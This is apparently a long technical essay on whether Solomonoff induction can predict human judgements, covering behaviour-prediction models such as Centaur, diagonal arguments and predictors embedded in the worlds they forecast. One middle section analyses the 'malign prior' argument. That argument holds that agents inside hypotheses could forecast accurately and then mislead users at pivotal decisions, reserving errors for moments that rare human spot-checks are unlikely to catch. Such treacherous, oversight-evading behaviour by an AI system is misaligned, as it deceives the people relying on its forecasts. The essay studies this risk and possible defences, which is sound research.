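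Critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions the step from matching behaviour to explaining it. The objection is serious for psychologists, but M isn't a theory of the mind either, and someone who only wants forecasts can accept the objection and still use Centaur.

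A more worrying criticism is that Centaur succeeds through shortcuts, such as using a participant's tendency to press the same button. Some critics removed everything except past choices and found that it kept most of its accuracy, though they tested only a few experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) repeated the test with eight similar models on 27 experiments. On a scale where the full text scores 1 and chance scores 0, removing the instructions reduced the score to 0.84, but replacing what participants saw and were told with vague placeholders reduced it to −0.12, and leaving only past choices reduced it to −0.26. Scores below chance suggest that the strange format disrupted the models' predictions, so the test probably exaggerates how much they need the missing content, but it still makes it unlikely that they rely only on shortcuts.

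Oh and Gobet also found that model size made little difference on familiar experiments. The losses of their eight main models, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, differed by only 0.04 bits per choice on these experiments, but by 0.35 bits on 18 new ones. Because the models all seem to reach the same limit on familiar experiments, Oh and Gobet suggest that such models can be used to estimate how predictable people are in them. However, they acknowledge that models trained in the same way could share a limit caused by their training.

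In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested many models on a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant consistently made it worse at predicting people, and the gap grew in newer models. Adding facts such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers made almost no difference. This is compatible with the interview study, where demographic details also added almost nothing and even a full interview didn't help with the money games. Personal information seems to help mainly with questions about people's attitudes and personality.

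### From measured predictors to M

The regret bound turns any measured predictor into a limit on M's loss, but the limit is too loose to be useful if it counts the bits needed to write out all the predictor's parameters. At four bits per parameter, the base model alone takes 280 billion bits, or about 280,000 bits for each of the roughly one million test choices.

It is better to count the program that trains the model. Suppose M has first read the text that Llama learned from and the choices of Centaur's training participants. A program that trains the network on this material and then forecasts the next choice might need only 100,000 bits. If so, leaving out the usual constant, M's average loss over the test would be at most 0.1 bits per choice more than Centaur's. That would put it at about 0.74 bits or less, below the 0.81 of the specialised models. Because this limit applies only to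 the average, M could still predict one particular person badly.

No such calculation can show how much better M would predict people than Centaur does. There may be a far more accurate program that nobody has found, and some of the apparent noise on a retest may depend on sleep or the morning's news, which M could use if its data included them. The convergence theorem also requires that a computable source produce a person's answers. The experiments can't establish this, because for any finite record of answers there is some program that reproduces it, whether or not the source is computable.

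There is also little evidence for the uses that interest philosophers most. These studies mainly cover questionnaires and laboratory tasks, whereas Christiano's procedure requires forecasts of what someone would conclude after days of thought. The participants also answered without seeing any forecast of their answers, so they could not react to one.

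## Checking for hypotheses in which agents try to influence the forecast

A short program can describe a whole universe, and a universe that runs for long enough may contain reasoning agents. M includes every program, so it includes these. If such agents worked out that their behaviour affects M's forecasts, they could predict accurately for a long time and then, at an important moment, mislead whoever relied on M. A prior is called "malign" if agents like these control a large share of its forecasts. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that they probably make up the largest part of M whenever someone uses it for an important decision. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument and collects replies. If the argument is right, then when we use M to forecast what a person would say, agents in another universe might choose the forecast to influence us.

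### The person in the sealed room

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor gives the example of a person who will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then report a conclusion. We give M the record from a sensor and ask it today to predict the bits that the person will produce in a year.

Xu lists four kinds of program that could predict what a person types. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates our universe from the beginning and then finds the person in it. The third may be the shortest of these three because the universe probably had simpler starting conditions than the Earth, and M does not penalize it for its long running time. But it needs an address that picks out one keyboard from everything that exists. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants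 simulate ours, and prints what they report.

Even a program as roundabout as the fourth can be shorter than a direct one. Xu imagines a programming language in which every character of a command has to appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to switch to Python with one long command, then write the rest in Python.

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then misleads must be longer than one that simply predicts well. This was true of the program that changes its answers at the first question about organ donation. Xu replies that the detour program needs no instruction about when to mislead, because its inhabitants decide that for themselves. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, points out that a full description still needs extra length to pick out a simulation in which the inhabitants intervene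 at this particular moment.

### Counting the bits

Suppose the direct hypothesis takes D bits to specify our universe's laws, its starting conditions and the sensor's address, so its weight is 2^−D. Suppose the detour takes C bits to reach agents who control an output and want to influence M's users. These agents must then choose which record to imitate.

The direct hypotheses in M cover records from everywhere, including the inside of a star. The agents can ignore nearly all of these, because nobody there uses M. Let f be the fraction of the direct hypotheses' total weight that belongs to records someone gives to M before an important decision. Agents who imitate only those records, in proportion to their direct weights, give each one a probability of about 2^−D/f. The detour therefore has a weight of 2^−C × 2^−D/f for our record, and

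detour weight / direct weight = 2^−C/f = 2^(S − C),

where S = log₂(1/f). This saving of S bits is called the "anthropic update". The agents take for granted that the record matters to someone using M, while the direct hypothesis has to pay for that information. D has cancelled out, so a complicated person is no safer from the argument than a simple one.

If f is one in a quadrillion, S is about 50 bits. The detour then has about a thousand times as much weight as the direct hypothesis if C is 40 bits, and about a thousandth as much if C is 60 bits.

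Xu estimates C using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The rules take a few bytes, a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life takes about eight, and an instruction to read one cell at intervals takes about two. Xu puts the total at roughly 16 bytes, or 128 bits, but allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu also guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of M that favours the agents' universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these fractions save only 30 to 40 bits. If C is 128 bits, the detour would still be at least 88 bits behind the direct hypothesis and would have a negligible effect on M's predictions. Christiano guessed in 2016 that C is no more than about 20 to 30 bits, which would give the detour at least as much weight as the direct hypothesis.

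S should be larger than 40 bits, because Xu's two fractions leave out how rare it is for anyone to use M. Xu separately guesses that our observations contain at least a million bytes of information about our using M, with a particular machine, for an important decision. If the agents saved all of that, the detour would win easily. But a million bytes seems far too much for facts that fit in one sentence. Most of a record that long would be details about our world, which the agents would also have to get right.

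Facts that fit in one sentence could also be written directly into a program. In the 2021 exchange *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen argues that Christiano must show that obtaining the anthropic update through agents takes fewer bits than writing it into a program. A program that picked out the records used for important decisions, and then continued them truthfully, would save the same number of bits without any agents to distort the result. The hypothesis with agents therefore has to be shorter than this program as well. Comparing them would require fixing a universal machine and finding good bounds on both lengths.

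Running many simulations doesn't help the agents much. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our world, each with roughly the same weight as the original. But picking out one simulation from a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain from having so many. Wyeth therefore denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one.

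### Whether the agents could control the output

The agents live in the machine's working memory and cannot see its output. Cohen considers a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might print 0, 1 or nothing. Even agents who understood the rest of the machine perfectly would face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. They might build an enormous beacon with no reason to think the machine reads it.

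Christiano replies that the direct hypothesis has the same difficulty. Very few of the possible output rules would read the bits from a particular camera on Earth, so the agents only need to control a larger share of the rules than that. They could try many channels at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter, running unusually high-energy experiments or building a quadrillion cameras. They could ignore any rule whose output they couldn't affect.

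This seems the right comparison, although the camera has the advantage of existing earlier in history, when there are fewer other things for an output rule to read. As a partial test, researchers could put an ordinary recording and a deliberate beacon in the same small artificial universe, then count how many short output rules read each one.

The agents also have to want to influence the forecast. Christiano notes that if a civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of trying, this adds only about 7 bits to C. Cohen objects that sensible agents don't pick a minor goal at random and then act as if nothing else mattered. He argues that if they have almost no chance of affecting the output, they have better uses for their resources. Wyeth suspects that caring so much about influencing other universes may be a philosophical mistake.

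Different civilisations might want different things, so their influence could cancel out. Xu answers that one simple universe might dominate any given version of M, or that a hundred equally influential civilisations might each have a 1 per cent chance of intervening. We know of only one civilisation, so it is hard to see what evidence could settle how common the necessary motives are.

### What dominance prevents

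Dominance still limits M's total loss, whatever the agents do. Suppose the detour leads the direct hypothesis by 30 bits, and the two have made the same predictions so far. Now the direct hypothesis predicts yes with certainty and the detour predicts no with certainty. Ignoring other hypotheses, M gives yes a probability of about one in a billion. If the person says yes, M loses 30 bits and the detour has no weight left. The agents could instead give the true answer a probability of 1/8 each time, but their lead would then shrink by 3 bits per answer and be gone after ten answers.

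The limit does not restrict when the errors happen, so the agents could save them for the decisions that matter most. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a relevant guarantee for a variant of M that uses a reflective oracle. A partial model may make forecasts only at selected moments, as long as a program can tell which moments those are. At those moments, the predictor's total log loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant plus the length of the model's description. Good forecasts elsewhere therefore can't offset extra errors at the important moments. But the predictor could still incur all of the allowed extra loss in a single disastrous forecast.

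The agents also lose weight only if M receives the true answer. In Taylor's example, someone gives M the person's answer after the year in the room. If people act on the forecast and cancel that year, M never receives an answer that could show the forecast was wrong. Christiano's coin, which sends 0.001 per cent of decisions to the person, would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a single false forecast. It would work better against agents who mislead often.

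Wyeth gives a reason to expect the danger to fade. The agents would intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and the number of short descriptions is limited. For example, at most about a million moments can have a description of 20 bits or fewer. As time passes without any interference, M should therefore come to give little weight to hypotheses containing such agents. However, simple moments run out very slowly, and Wyeth accepts that the danger could last for many years.

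### Whether the agents could know enough about M

No program can compute M, so agents inside a program cannot compute it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) asks how these agents could then use their influence over M to steer it. They could look for people who use a computable approximation, which they could study. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow, so the agents couldn't influence the approximation.

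Timing is also a problem for the agents. If they simulate a world where someone runs their program, the simulation contains a slower copy of themselves, so they might produce the output that people would read before they can identify it.

Commenters on the post reply that steering a process can take much less computation than running it. An expert on a government panel can guess how officials will choose between ten advisers without building a copy of the government. Chess programs play well even if they treat moves far ahead as random. One commenter suggests a prior over a finite list of programs that all finish, some of which contain clever agents. This prior would be computable, so the argument doesn't depend on uncomputability alone. nostalgebraist answers that small errors may grow when agents reason about predictors that contain approximations of those agents, and that nobody has shown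 otherwise.

The sealed room is a relatively easy case for the agents. The person inside does not see M's forecast, so if a program can describe that person, the agents can work out the answer without computing M. They only need to guess that someone outside will use M. Their task gets harder once earlier forecasts have changed the world they have to simulate. A formal model of agents with limited computing power, with a proof of how well they could estimate the effect of their output, would show whether nostalgebraist's objection succeeds.

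Wyeth, who used to reject the argument, now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. But for the argument to work, the agents' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about other universes. Our own universe must also be computable, and preferably simple. Wyeth guesses that M "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems reasonable because so many separate conditions must hold, though no estimate of C or S is firm enough to support a confident answer either way.

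### Changing the predictor

Wyeth attributes the weakness to M's prior, which does not assume that M runs on a computer. Under that prior, the data could have come from a dust cloud, so it is improbable that they come from a sensor attached to a predictor. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument for this weakness depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, similarly expects the problem in any powerful predictor that favours simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason about other universes. If so, replacing M with another predictor of this kind would not solve the problem.

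Taylor considers building the anthropic update into the predictor, so that it starts by assuming a predictor is receiving its data. Aliens could respond by building many such predictors, giving them the same record as ours and then continuing it with a message of their own. Most predictors that had seen our record would then belong to aliens. We might try to exclude simulated people, but the aliens could use real planets as zoos and secretly influence what the person in the room says. Giving more weight to planets with more influence over the universe might help, but the predictor would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. Taylor is pessimistic about getting this right.

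The choice of universal machine offers another defence, because C and S both depend on it. Xu suggests letting precise historical data determine the machine. Agents would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out whether our version of M favours them. The defence works only if such simulations are difficult and the agents can't coordinate across universes.

A commenter on Taylor's post proposes letting hypotheses use the predictor's own source code and a model of physics while adding little to their length. This resembles putting background knowledge on an extra input tape. The detour's weight can never exceed 2^−C, so the direct hypothesis is sure to outweigh it once the background cuts the direct hypothesis's length below C, provided the background doesn't also shorten the detour. Putting a library in front of the data is less useful here, because agents who simulate the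 Earth well enough can reproduce the library too.

Cohen and colleagues designed a predictor that asks the person when its leading hypotheses disagree. This would help only if the direct hypothesis counted as a leading one. If the detour is 30 bits ahead, the direct hypothesis has about a billionth of its weight, and with a cut-off low enough to include it, the predictor might have to ask the person about almost everything.

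## Testing whether the predictor can predict itself

Because no program can compute M, M is also limited in predicting data that depend on its own forecasts. Its hypotheses are all programs, so a process that works out M's forecast and reacts to it may match none of them. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which builds, for any predictor, a sequence that contradicts its forecast at every step.

### A bad sequence for every computable predictor

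To build the sequence, we look up the predictor's forecast, append the bit with the lower probability, and repeat. If the two probabilities are equal, we append a 1.

The toy mixture of a fair coin, "all zeros" and "alternate 01" initially gives 0 a probability of 5/7, so the sequence starts with 1. That rules out every hypothesis except the coin, so all later forecasts are 1/2 and the sequence is 1111... The mixture never learns this pattern because none of its hypotheses describes it.

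Adding "all ones" to the mixture lets it learn this sequence, but there is then another sequence it cannot learn. Suppose the new hypothesis has weight 1/16, the same as the alternating rule. The mixture now gives a probability of 5/8 that the first bit is 0, so the new sequence also starts with 1. The mixture then gives a probability of 2/3 that the next bit is 1, so the next bit is 0, which eliminates "all ones". Only the coin is left, and the enlarged mixture never learns the sequence 10111...

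Every computable predictor has a bad sequence like this, and the sequence is computable too, since a program can run the predictor and append whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. A program may never be able to confirm that a probability is exactly 1/2, so the proof in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* uses approximate forecasts. If the program computes each forecast to within 0.01 and appends the bit with the lower estimated probability, the true probability of that bit is never above 0.51. The predictor's log loss is then at least 0.97 bits at every step.

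If the predictor's program has 1,000 bits, the program for its bad sequence is slightly longer. Over a million steps, the predictor loses at least 970,000 bits, while M loses little more than 1,000. Therefore, no computable predictor, including Centaur, can match M's guarantee.

### Putnam's version and his exception for science

Putnam first made a version of this argument in 1963, against Carnap. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam required two things of an ideal method. First, it should learn every computable pattern, meaning that if the pattern is real, the probability the method gives to its continuing eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there. Second, it should be possible to compute how many more confirming cases would raise that probability above 1/2. Putnam proved that no method of Carnap's kind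 can meet both requirements. Later accounts, like the one above, usually replace the second requirement with the simpler and stronger one that the method be computable.

Carnap replied that it was fairly plausible to require computability, but not to require learning every computable pattern. Solomonoff's theory instead keeps the learning requirement and gives up computability.

Putnam thought ordinary science could meet both requirements. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, scientists following this method will eventually adopt it and never abandon it.

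Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, objects that the method needs an outside supply of proposals. If a program supplies them, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and has a bad sequence of its own. For example, if a scientist always adds "all ones" to the toy mixture after four ones in a row, the sequence built against the whole procedure has 0 as its fifth bit. If no program could supply the proposals, the method relies on something uncomputable, and a Bayesian mixture could use the same supply. Sterkenburg concludes that either science cannot discover some computable patterns or science is uncomputable. This seems right, and it means Putnam's argument doesn't count against probabilistic methods in particular.

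### Why M escapes the simple argument

The same recipe doesn't produce a computable sequence for M, because no program can compute M's forecasts. Leike and Hutter use the recipe itself to prove this. If a program could compute the forecasts, then some program, say 1,000 bits long, could also generate the sequence built against M. M would lose at least 1,001 bits over the first 1,001 steps of that sequence, but dominance limits its loss there to 1,000 bits.

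The recipe above doesn't rule out a program that approximates the forecasts from below, as we can do with M's probabilities for whole strings. Such a program could confirm that the probability of a 1 was above 1/2 whenever this was true, but it could never confirm that it wasn't, and the recipe needs an answer either way at every step.

Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg later gave a simpler proof, which adapts Putnam's original construction. It assumes that the forecasts are lower semicomputable and uses the following program:

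1. Consider longer and longer runs of ones, and for each run approximate from below M's probability of another 1. Work on all the runs in parallel, since there is no way to tell which calculation will succeed.
2. When the approximation for some run passes 1/2, print that run and then a 0.
3. Do the same again, starting from the bits already printed.

The program never gets stuck. Any finite string followed by ones forever is a computable sequence, so M's probability of another 1 must eventually pass 1/2. The program therefore prints infinitely many zeros, and M gives each one a probability below 1/2. M's loss on each zero is more than one bit, so its total loss is infinite. But M's total loss on a computable sequence is finite, so the assumption must be false.

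We can try this program on Laplace's rule, whose forecasts are computable. After a single 1, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next bit is 1, so the program prints a 0. This brings the probability back to 1/2. The program then prints a 1, which raises the probability to 3/5, so it prints another 0. The result is 101010..., an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns.

Leike and Hutter's proof uses the sequence of repeated bits on which unnormalised M's probability for the repetition does not tend to 1. Suppose we could approach M's forecasts from below. Then we could also approach from below the forecasts of a rival that copies M on the odd-numbered bits and gives every repetition a probability of 1. The rival would belong to M's class, so M's regret relative to it would be bounded. But M's loss exceeds the rival's by at least some fixed amount on infinitely many repetitions,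 so its regret grows without bound. This contradiction shows that we cannot approach M's forecasts from below.

A shorter argument shows that no program can approximate normalised M's forecasts from below. The probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to one, so a program that approximated both from below could compute each to any precision. But the earlier argument showed that these forecasts are not computable.

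The table lists the levels that Leike and Hutter proved, which are also in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). The last row holds for some universal machines.

| Predictor | Probabilities of whole strings | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable, but a program cannot approach them from below or from above |
| Normalised M | Limit-computable, with the same restriction | Limit-computable, with the same restriction |
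| M without the programs that stop producing output | A program can approach them from above, if it has a halting oracle | Limit-computable only with a halting oracle |

A program that approximates one of M's forecasts can therefore never tell when it is safe to write down the opposite bit.

### M as a source and M as a forecaster

In one sense M does belong to its own class, as the source we get by feeding coin tosses to the universal machine. M can't improve on its forecasts for this source, because it already uses the true probabilities.

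Working out M's forecasts, however, is a process outside the class. Suppose each question in a list gives a string and asks whether normalised M would assign a probability above 1/2 to a 1 coming next. No program can answer all such questions correctly, because a program that could would also be able to produce the sequence built against M. The guarantees for a person's answers assumed that some program computes those answers or their probabilities, so they don't cover an oracle that reports M's forecasts or a person who somehow always knows them.

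### What M does on the sequence built against it

No program can print the sequence built against M, but the sequence still exists as a mathematical object because M's forecasts determine every bit once we choose a universal machine. We can work out what normalised M does on this sequence from two facts.

Each bit has a probability of at most 1/2 when it appears, so M loses at least 1 bit per step and at least n bits over n steps. But the fair coin is one of M's hypotheses. If it has weight 2^−c, dominance gives

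n ≤ M's log loss on the first n bits ≤ n + c.

The amounts by which M's loss exceeds 1 bit at each step therefore add up to at most c bits over the infinite sequence. None of these amounts is negative, so they must go to zero, and M's forecasts converge to 1/2.

Suppose c is 10. Each time M gives the next bit a probability of 0.4 or less, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the coin would, so this can happen at most 31 times. A probability of 0.49 or less can occur at most 343 times. The toy mixture converges even faster on its own bad sequence. It loses 1.81 bits on the first step, when it gives the 1 a probability of 2/7, and exactly 1 bit on every later step.

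M therefore ends up treating a deterministic sequence as a series of coin tosses. No program could do much better. If a computable predictor has a 1,000-bit program, M's loss is at most 1,000 bits more than the predictor's. M loses at least n bits, so the predictor must lose at least n − 1,000 bits, which is at most 1,000 fewer than guessing would lose.

The sequence also counts as random by the standard definition. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives Levin's test: a sequence is random if M's probability for its first n bits never exceeds a fair coin's by more than some fixed factor. Here M's probability is at most 2^−n, which is the coin's probability, so the sequence passes. One consequence is that, in the long run, half of its bits are ones.

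*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) proves that some universal mixtures never converge to the true probabilities on some random sequences, so randomness alone does not guarantee convergence. On those sequences, gains on some bits can offset losses on others, whereas M loses at least 1 bit at every step of the sequence built to defeat its predictions.

### Asking a predictor for what it will not predict

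In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano remarks that his function Predict would give every outcome the same probability if asked to predict what it won't predict. His procedure needs coin flips that Predict can't foresee, and he suggests using such self-predictions to generate them.

The derivation for M supports this remark, and it requires only that the predictor give the fair coin some positive weight, so it also works for a small computable mixture. A predictor that gives the coin no weight can do far worse. For example, a rule that always assigns probability 0.9 to the last bit repeating will face a sequence that switches every time, and will lose 3.3 bits per step forever. Even when the coin has positive weight, the forecasts need only approach 1/2 over time, so early ones may be far from it.

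A forecast of 1/2 also means something different for M than for Predict. Christiano assumes that Predict can run on a physical machine. If it is an ordinary program, the sequence it fails to predict is computable, and someone with a copy of Predict could continue that sequence without error, even though Predict's own forecasts are 1/2. Nobody limited to running programs could do this for the corresponding sequence for M.

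### When M can predict its own forecasts

M can learn to predict the forecasts of any computable predictor, as long as the data that the predictor sees is also computable. For example, it could learn to predict Centaur's forecasts about a computable person. On suitable data, M can also predict a record of its own forecasts.

Suppose every odd-numbered bit is 1, and the bit after it records whether normalised M gave that 1 a probability above 1/2, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A program can produce this sequence, even though the records depend on M. The rule "every odd-numbered bit is 1" is computable, so the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues applies, and normalised M's probability for these bits tends to 1 whatever the records contain. From some point on, every record is therefore 1. The whole sequence has only finitely many zeros, and a program can list their positions. So M learns to predict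 the records too.

This works because the forecasts settle well away from 1/2. If the odd-numbered bits came from a fair coin, M's probability of a 1 might approach 1/2 while occasionally crossing it. A record of which bit M favoured might then never become predictable, even though the forecasts were nearly perfect.

The records also differ from the sequence built against M because each one describes a forecast M has already made about a different bit. In the sequence built against M, each bit depends on M's forecast for that same bit. Whenever M gives one value the higher probability, the other appears, so M can never favour the correct value.

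The diagonal argument is usually not a problem when people use M to predict someone's judgements. It does not weaken the earlier guarantees if a program describes how the person answers and the person never sees M's forecasts.

### Adding a halting oracle

With a more powerful computer, a predictor could compute M's forecasts, but not necessarily its own. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that a program with a halting oracle can compute anything limit-computable, which includes M's forecasts to any required precision. We could therefore define a stronger mixture, M₁, over every semimeasure that a program with a halting oracle can approach from below.

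M₁ can learn the sequence built against M. A program with the oracle can generate it by computing M's forecast at each step, with a smaller margin of error each time, and appending the bit that looks less likely. If this program is 500 bits long, M₁'s total loss over the first million steps is at most 500 bits, while M's is about a million.

But there is also a sequence built against M₁. Both of the earlier proofs still work if we replace "program" with "program that has a halting oracle", so no program with that oracle can compute M₁'s forecasts or even approach them from below. Computing them would take a stronger oracle, one that determines whether programs using the ordinary oracle ever stop. A third mixture with that stronger oracle could learn the sequence built against M₁, but there would be another sequence built against the third mixture. Sterkenburg points out that the two proofs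 work at every level of this hierarchy.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) traces the difficulty to hypotheses that run forever without producing a bit. The predictor needs an oracle to avoid getting stuck on them, but a halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't have one, so it can't answer questions about the predictor itself.

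An oracle could be asked about programs that use the same oracle. If a program returns a bit, the oracle must report that bit, but if the program runs forever, the oracle may report either one. This still fails because a program could ask the oracle what the program will return and then return the opposite, as in the halting proof. Kusum uses reflective oracles, which avoid the contradiction by answering at random in such cases.

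Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam was right" and that no universal method exists, meaning that no possible method does about as well as all the others. If the possible methods are the computable ones, any predictor that matches them all is uncomputable and so isn't among them. If we also allow limit-computable methods, M is among them, but it doesn't match them all, because another limit-computable predictor can produce the sequence built against M. Every higher level of the hierarchy has the same problem.

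This counts against calling M the best possible method, but defining an ideal forecast requires only a guarantee relative to computable predictors, and M has one. A predictor that can run could instead have a guarantee relative to a smaller class, as *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) does. For instance, a mixture of all the predictors that meet some fixed time limit is computable. The diagonal argument then shows only that the mixture must take longer than that limit.

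## Predicting a world that contains the predictor and reacts to it

Suppose a town could somehow run M, and each morning a board by the bridge showed M's probability that the bridge would jam that day. Some drivers would stay away when a jam looked likely. A program that simulated the whole town would have to simulate the board, and therefore compute M's forecasts. No program can do that, so none of M's hypotheses describes the town completely and correctly.

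M only forecasts the data it receives, so it may not need a complete account of the world. If drivers ignored the board showing M's forecast, a program might still describe the record of jams. But suppose that when the board shows p, the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.6p. A program that could compute this chance after every possible record could also compute M's forecast, by subtracting the chance from 0.9 and dividing by 0.6. For instance, a chance of 0.54 would mean a forecast of 0.6. No program can compute M's forecasts, so none can compute the chances of a jam either, and the source of the data is outside M's class.

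*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans with a universal mixture. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but it is uncomputable and so "made out of a different sort of stuff" from the environments it considers.

### Devices that have to describe themselves

A physical computer in the town would face a different problem, because it would need to store a model of a town that includes the computer. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. A simple count makes the result plausible. If a world has 12 bits and the observer's notebook takes up 10 of them, the notebook can be in 1,024 states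 but the world can be in 4,096, so some different states of the world must leave the same notes.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, divide his case into three arguments. In two of them, which concern storage, Popper argues that the predictor can't describe its own describing or hold enough information about itself. In the third, he uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a computer can't predict whether it will later manage to answer a certain mathematical question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone could build the computer to return an error message whenever it meets such a question, and that this message would be easy to predict.

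These storage limits don't apply to M, which is a mathematical definition and has no memory. Giving a computer more memory wouldn't make M's forecasts computable.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that any computer must fail to predict some facts about the world that contains it, regardless of its memory or what it can compute. Suppose a computer will display yes or no at noon. Take every possible state of the world in which it displays yes, and use the laws of physics to work out what each becomes by midnight. Now ask the computer whether the world at midnight will be outside this set of midnight states. If it displays yes, the world will be inside the set, and if it displays no, the world will be outside, so both answers are wrong. Giving the computer more time or a halting oracle doesn't help, and neither does loading the correct answer into it beforehand.

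Wolpert also shows that for any single question, there is a device that can answer it, so a question that one computer cannot answer may be easy for another.

Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, and a second system that reads the slip and does the opposite. An observer outside the universe can predict what the second system will do. The laws of nature fix both what is written on the slip and the action that follows, and the observer's forecast is separate from the slip, so it can match the action. For the predictor inside the universe, the slip is the forecast, and those laws don't guarantee that the two match. The second system doesn't need free will, since an ordinary computer can be wired to reverse its input. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, poses the same puzzle for an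 intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle and has to reveal its forecast to such a device.

Most predictions avoid this problem because they hardly affect the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of Jupiter, whose orbit we can calculate while ignoring the gravitational effect of the calculation.

### Does it matter that M can't believe in such a world?

In a 2009 online exchange, Yudkowsky argued that M does not need to assume that the universe is computable, because its guarantee concerns ways of reasoning. If someone reasons computably about a universe they believe to be uncomputable, their reasoning is still one of the programs in M's mixture, so they can't beat M by more than a fixed number of bits. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, accepted this for ordinary people, but asked what would happen if a person could think using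 some uncomputable part of physics.

Dai then tried to find a simple method that beats M. In one example, a being with a halting oracle produces the sequence built against M. M's best guess is always wrong on this sequence, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky objected to counting right and wrong guesses, because M's log loss on this sequence is almost as low as a fair coin's.

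Dai's next example, which has no adversary, uses the busy beaver function BB(n). This is roughly the largest number that a program of size n can print before stopping, and it grows faster than any computable function. The sequence is BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever happens, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if a zero appears and nothing otherwise. A person who knows how the sequence is defined can see that it is best to bet on 1 every time after the first few rounds. Someone following M would bet on 0 whenever M gave it a probability above 2^−100. This happens repeatedly at Hutter's magic numbers, the positions with short descriptions, and those bets lose.

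This example is sound, because the regret bound limits extra log loss but not the winnings lost on a sequence that no program can produce. But each mistake loses only 2^−100, and the game needs a payoff that makes such tiny probabilities matter. Yudkowsky had asked for a natural case, and this one is still rather artificial.

Another objection on Dai's side comes from *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, which describes an alien who claims to have a device that determines the truth of any statement in some logic. Most people would give this claim a small but positive probability. An inductive method built on that logic gives it zero, because the logic can't describe such a device. A wider prior would have the same problem with some more powerful device. The page also gives an argument that applies to any prior. The phrase "the first string whose probability is below some extremely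 small number" is itself a short description of that string, so a prior that really favoured short descriptions would have given the string a higher probability.

M can still use the output of a device when none of its hypotheses can describe how the device works. Suppose the alien's device prints a sequence that no program can produce, and a screen repeats each bit a moment later. One of M's hypotheses treats the device's output as coin tosses and copies each bit to predict the screen, so M can learn to predict the screen from the device's output.

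For the town, though, Dai's question about people with uncomputable help is practical, because anyone who reads M's forecasts on the board has such help. Suppose the mayor reads M's forecast of a yes-or-no decision each morning and then does the opposite of whichever option M rates as more likely. A shopkeeper who also reads the board can predict the mayor perfectly. M loses at least one bit a day, so after 1,000 days it is at least 1,000 bits behind the shopkeeper. Yudkowsky's guarantee doesn't apply, because the shopkeeper's forecasts are computable only given the board's contents.

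A second predictor could, like the shopkeeper, take the board as an input and keep its own forecasts secret. The mayor's rule, "do the opposite of the board", is a short program, so the bound for predictors that take their inputs as given applies, even though the board's forecasts are uncomputable. If the program is 100 bits long, the second predictor's errors add up to at most about 69, plus a constant. The mayor is therefore unpredictable only to the predictor whose forecasts the mayor reads.

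### Does M treat itself as outside the world?

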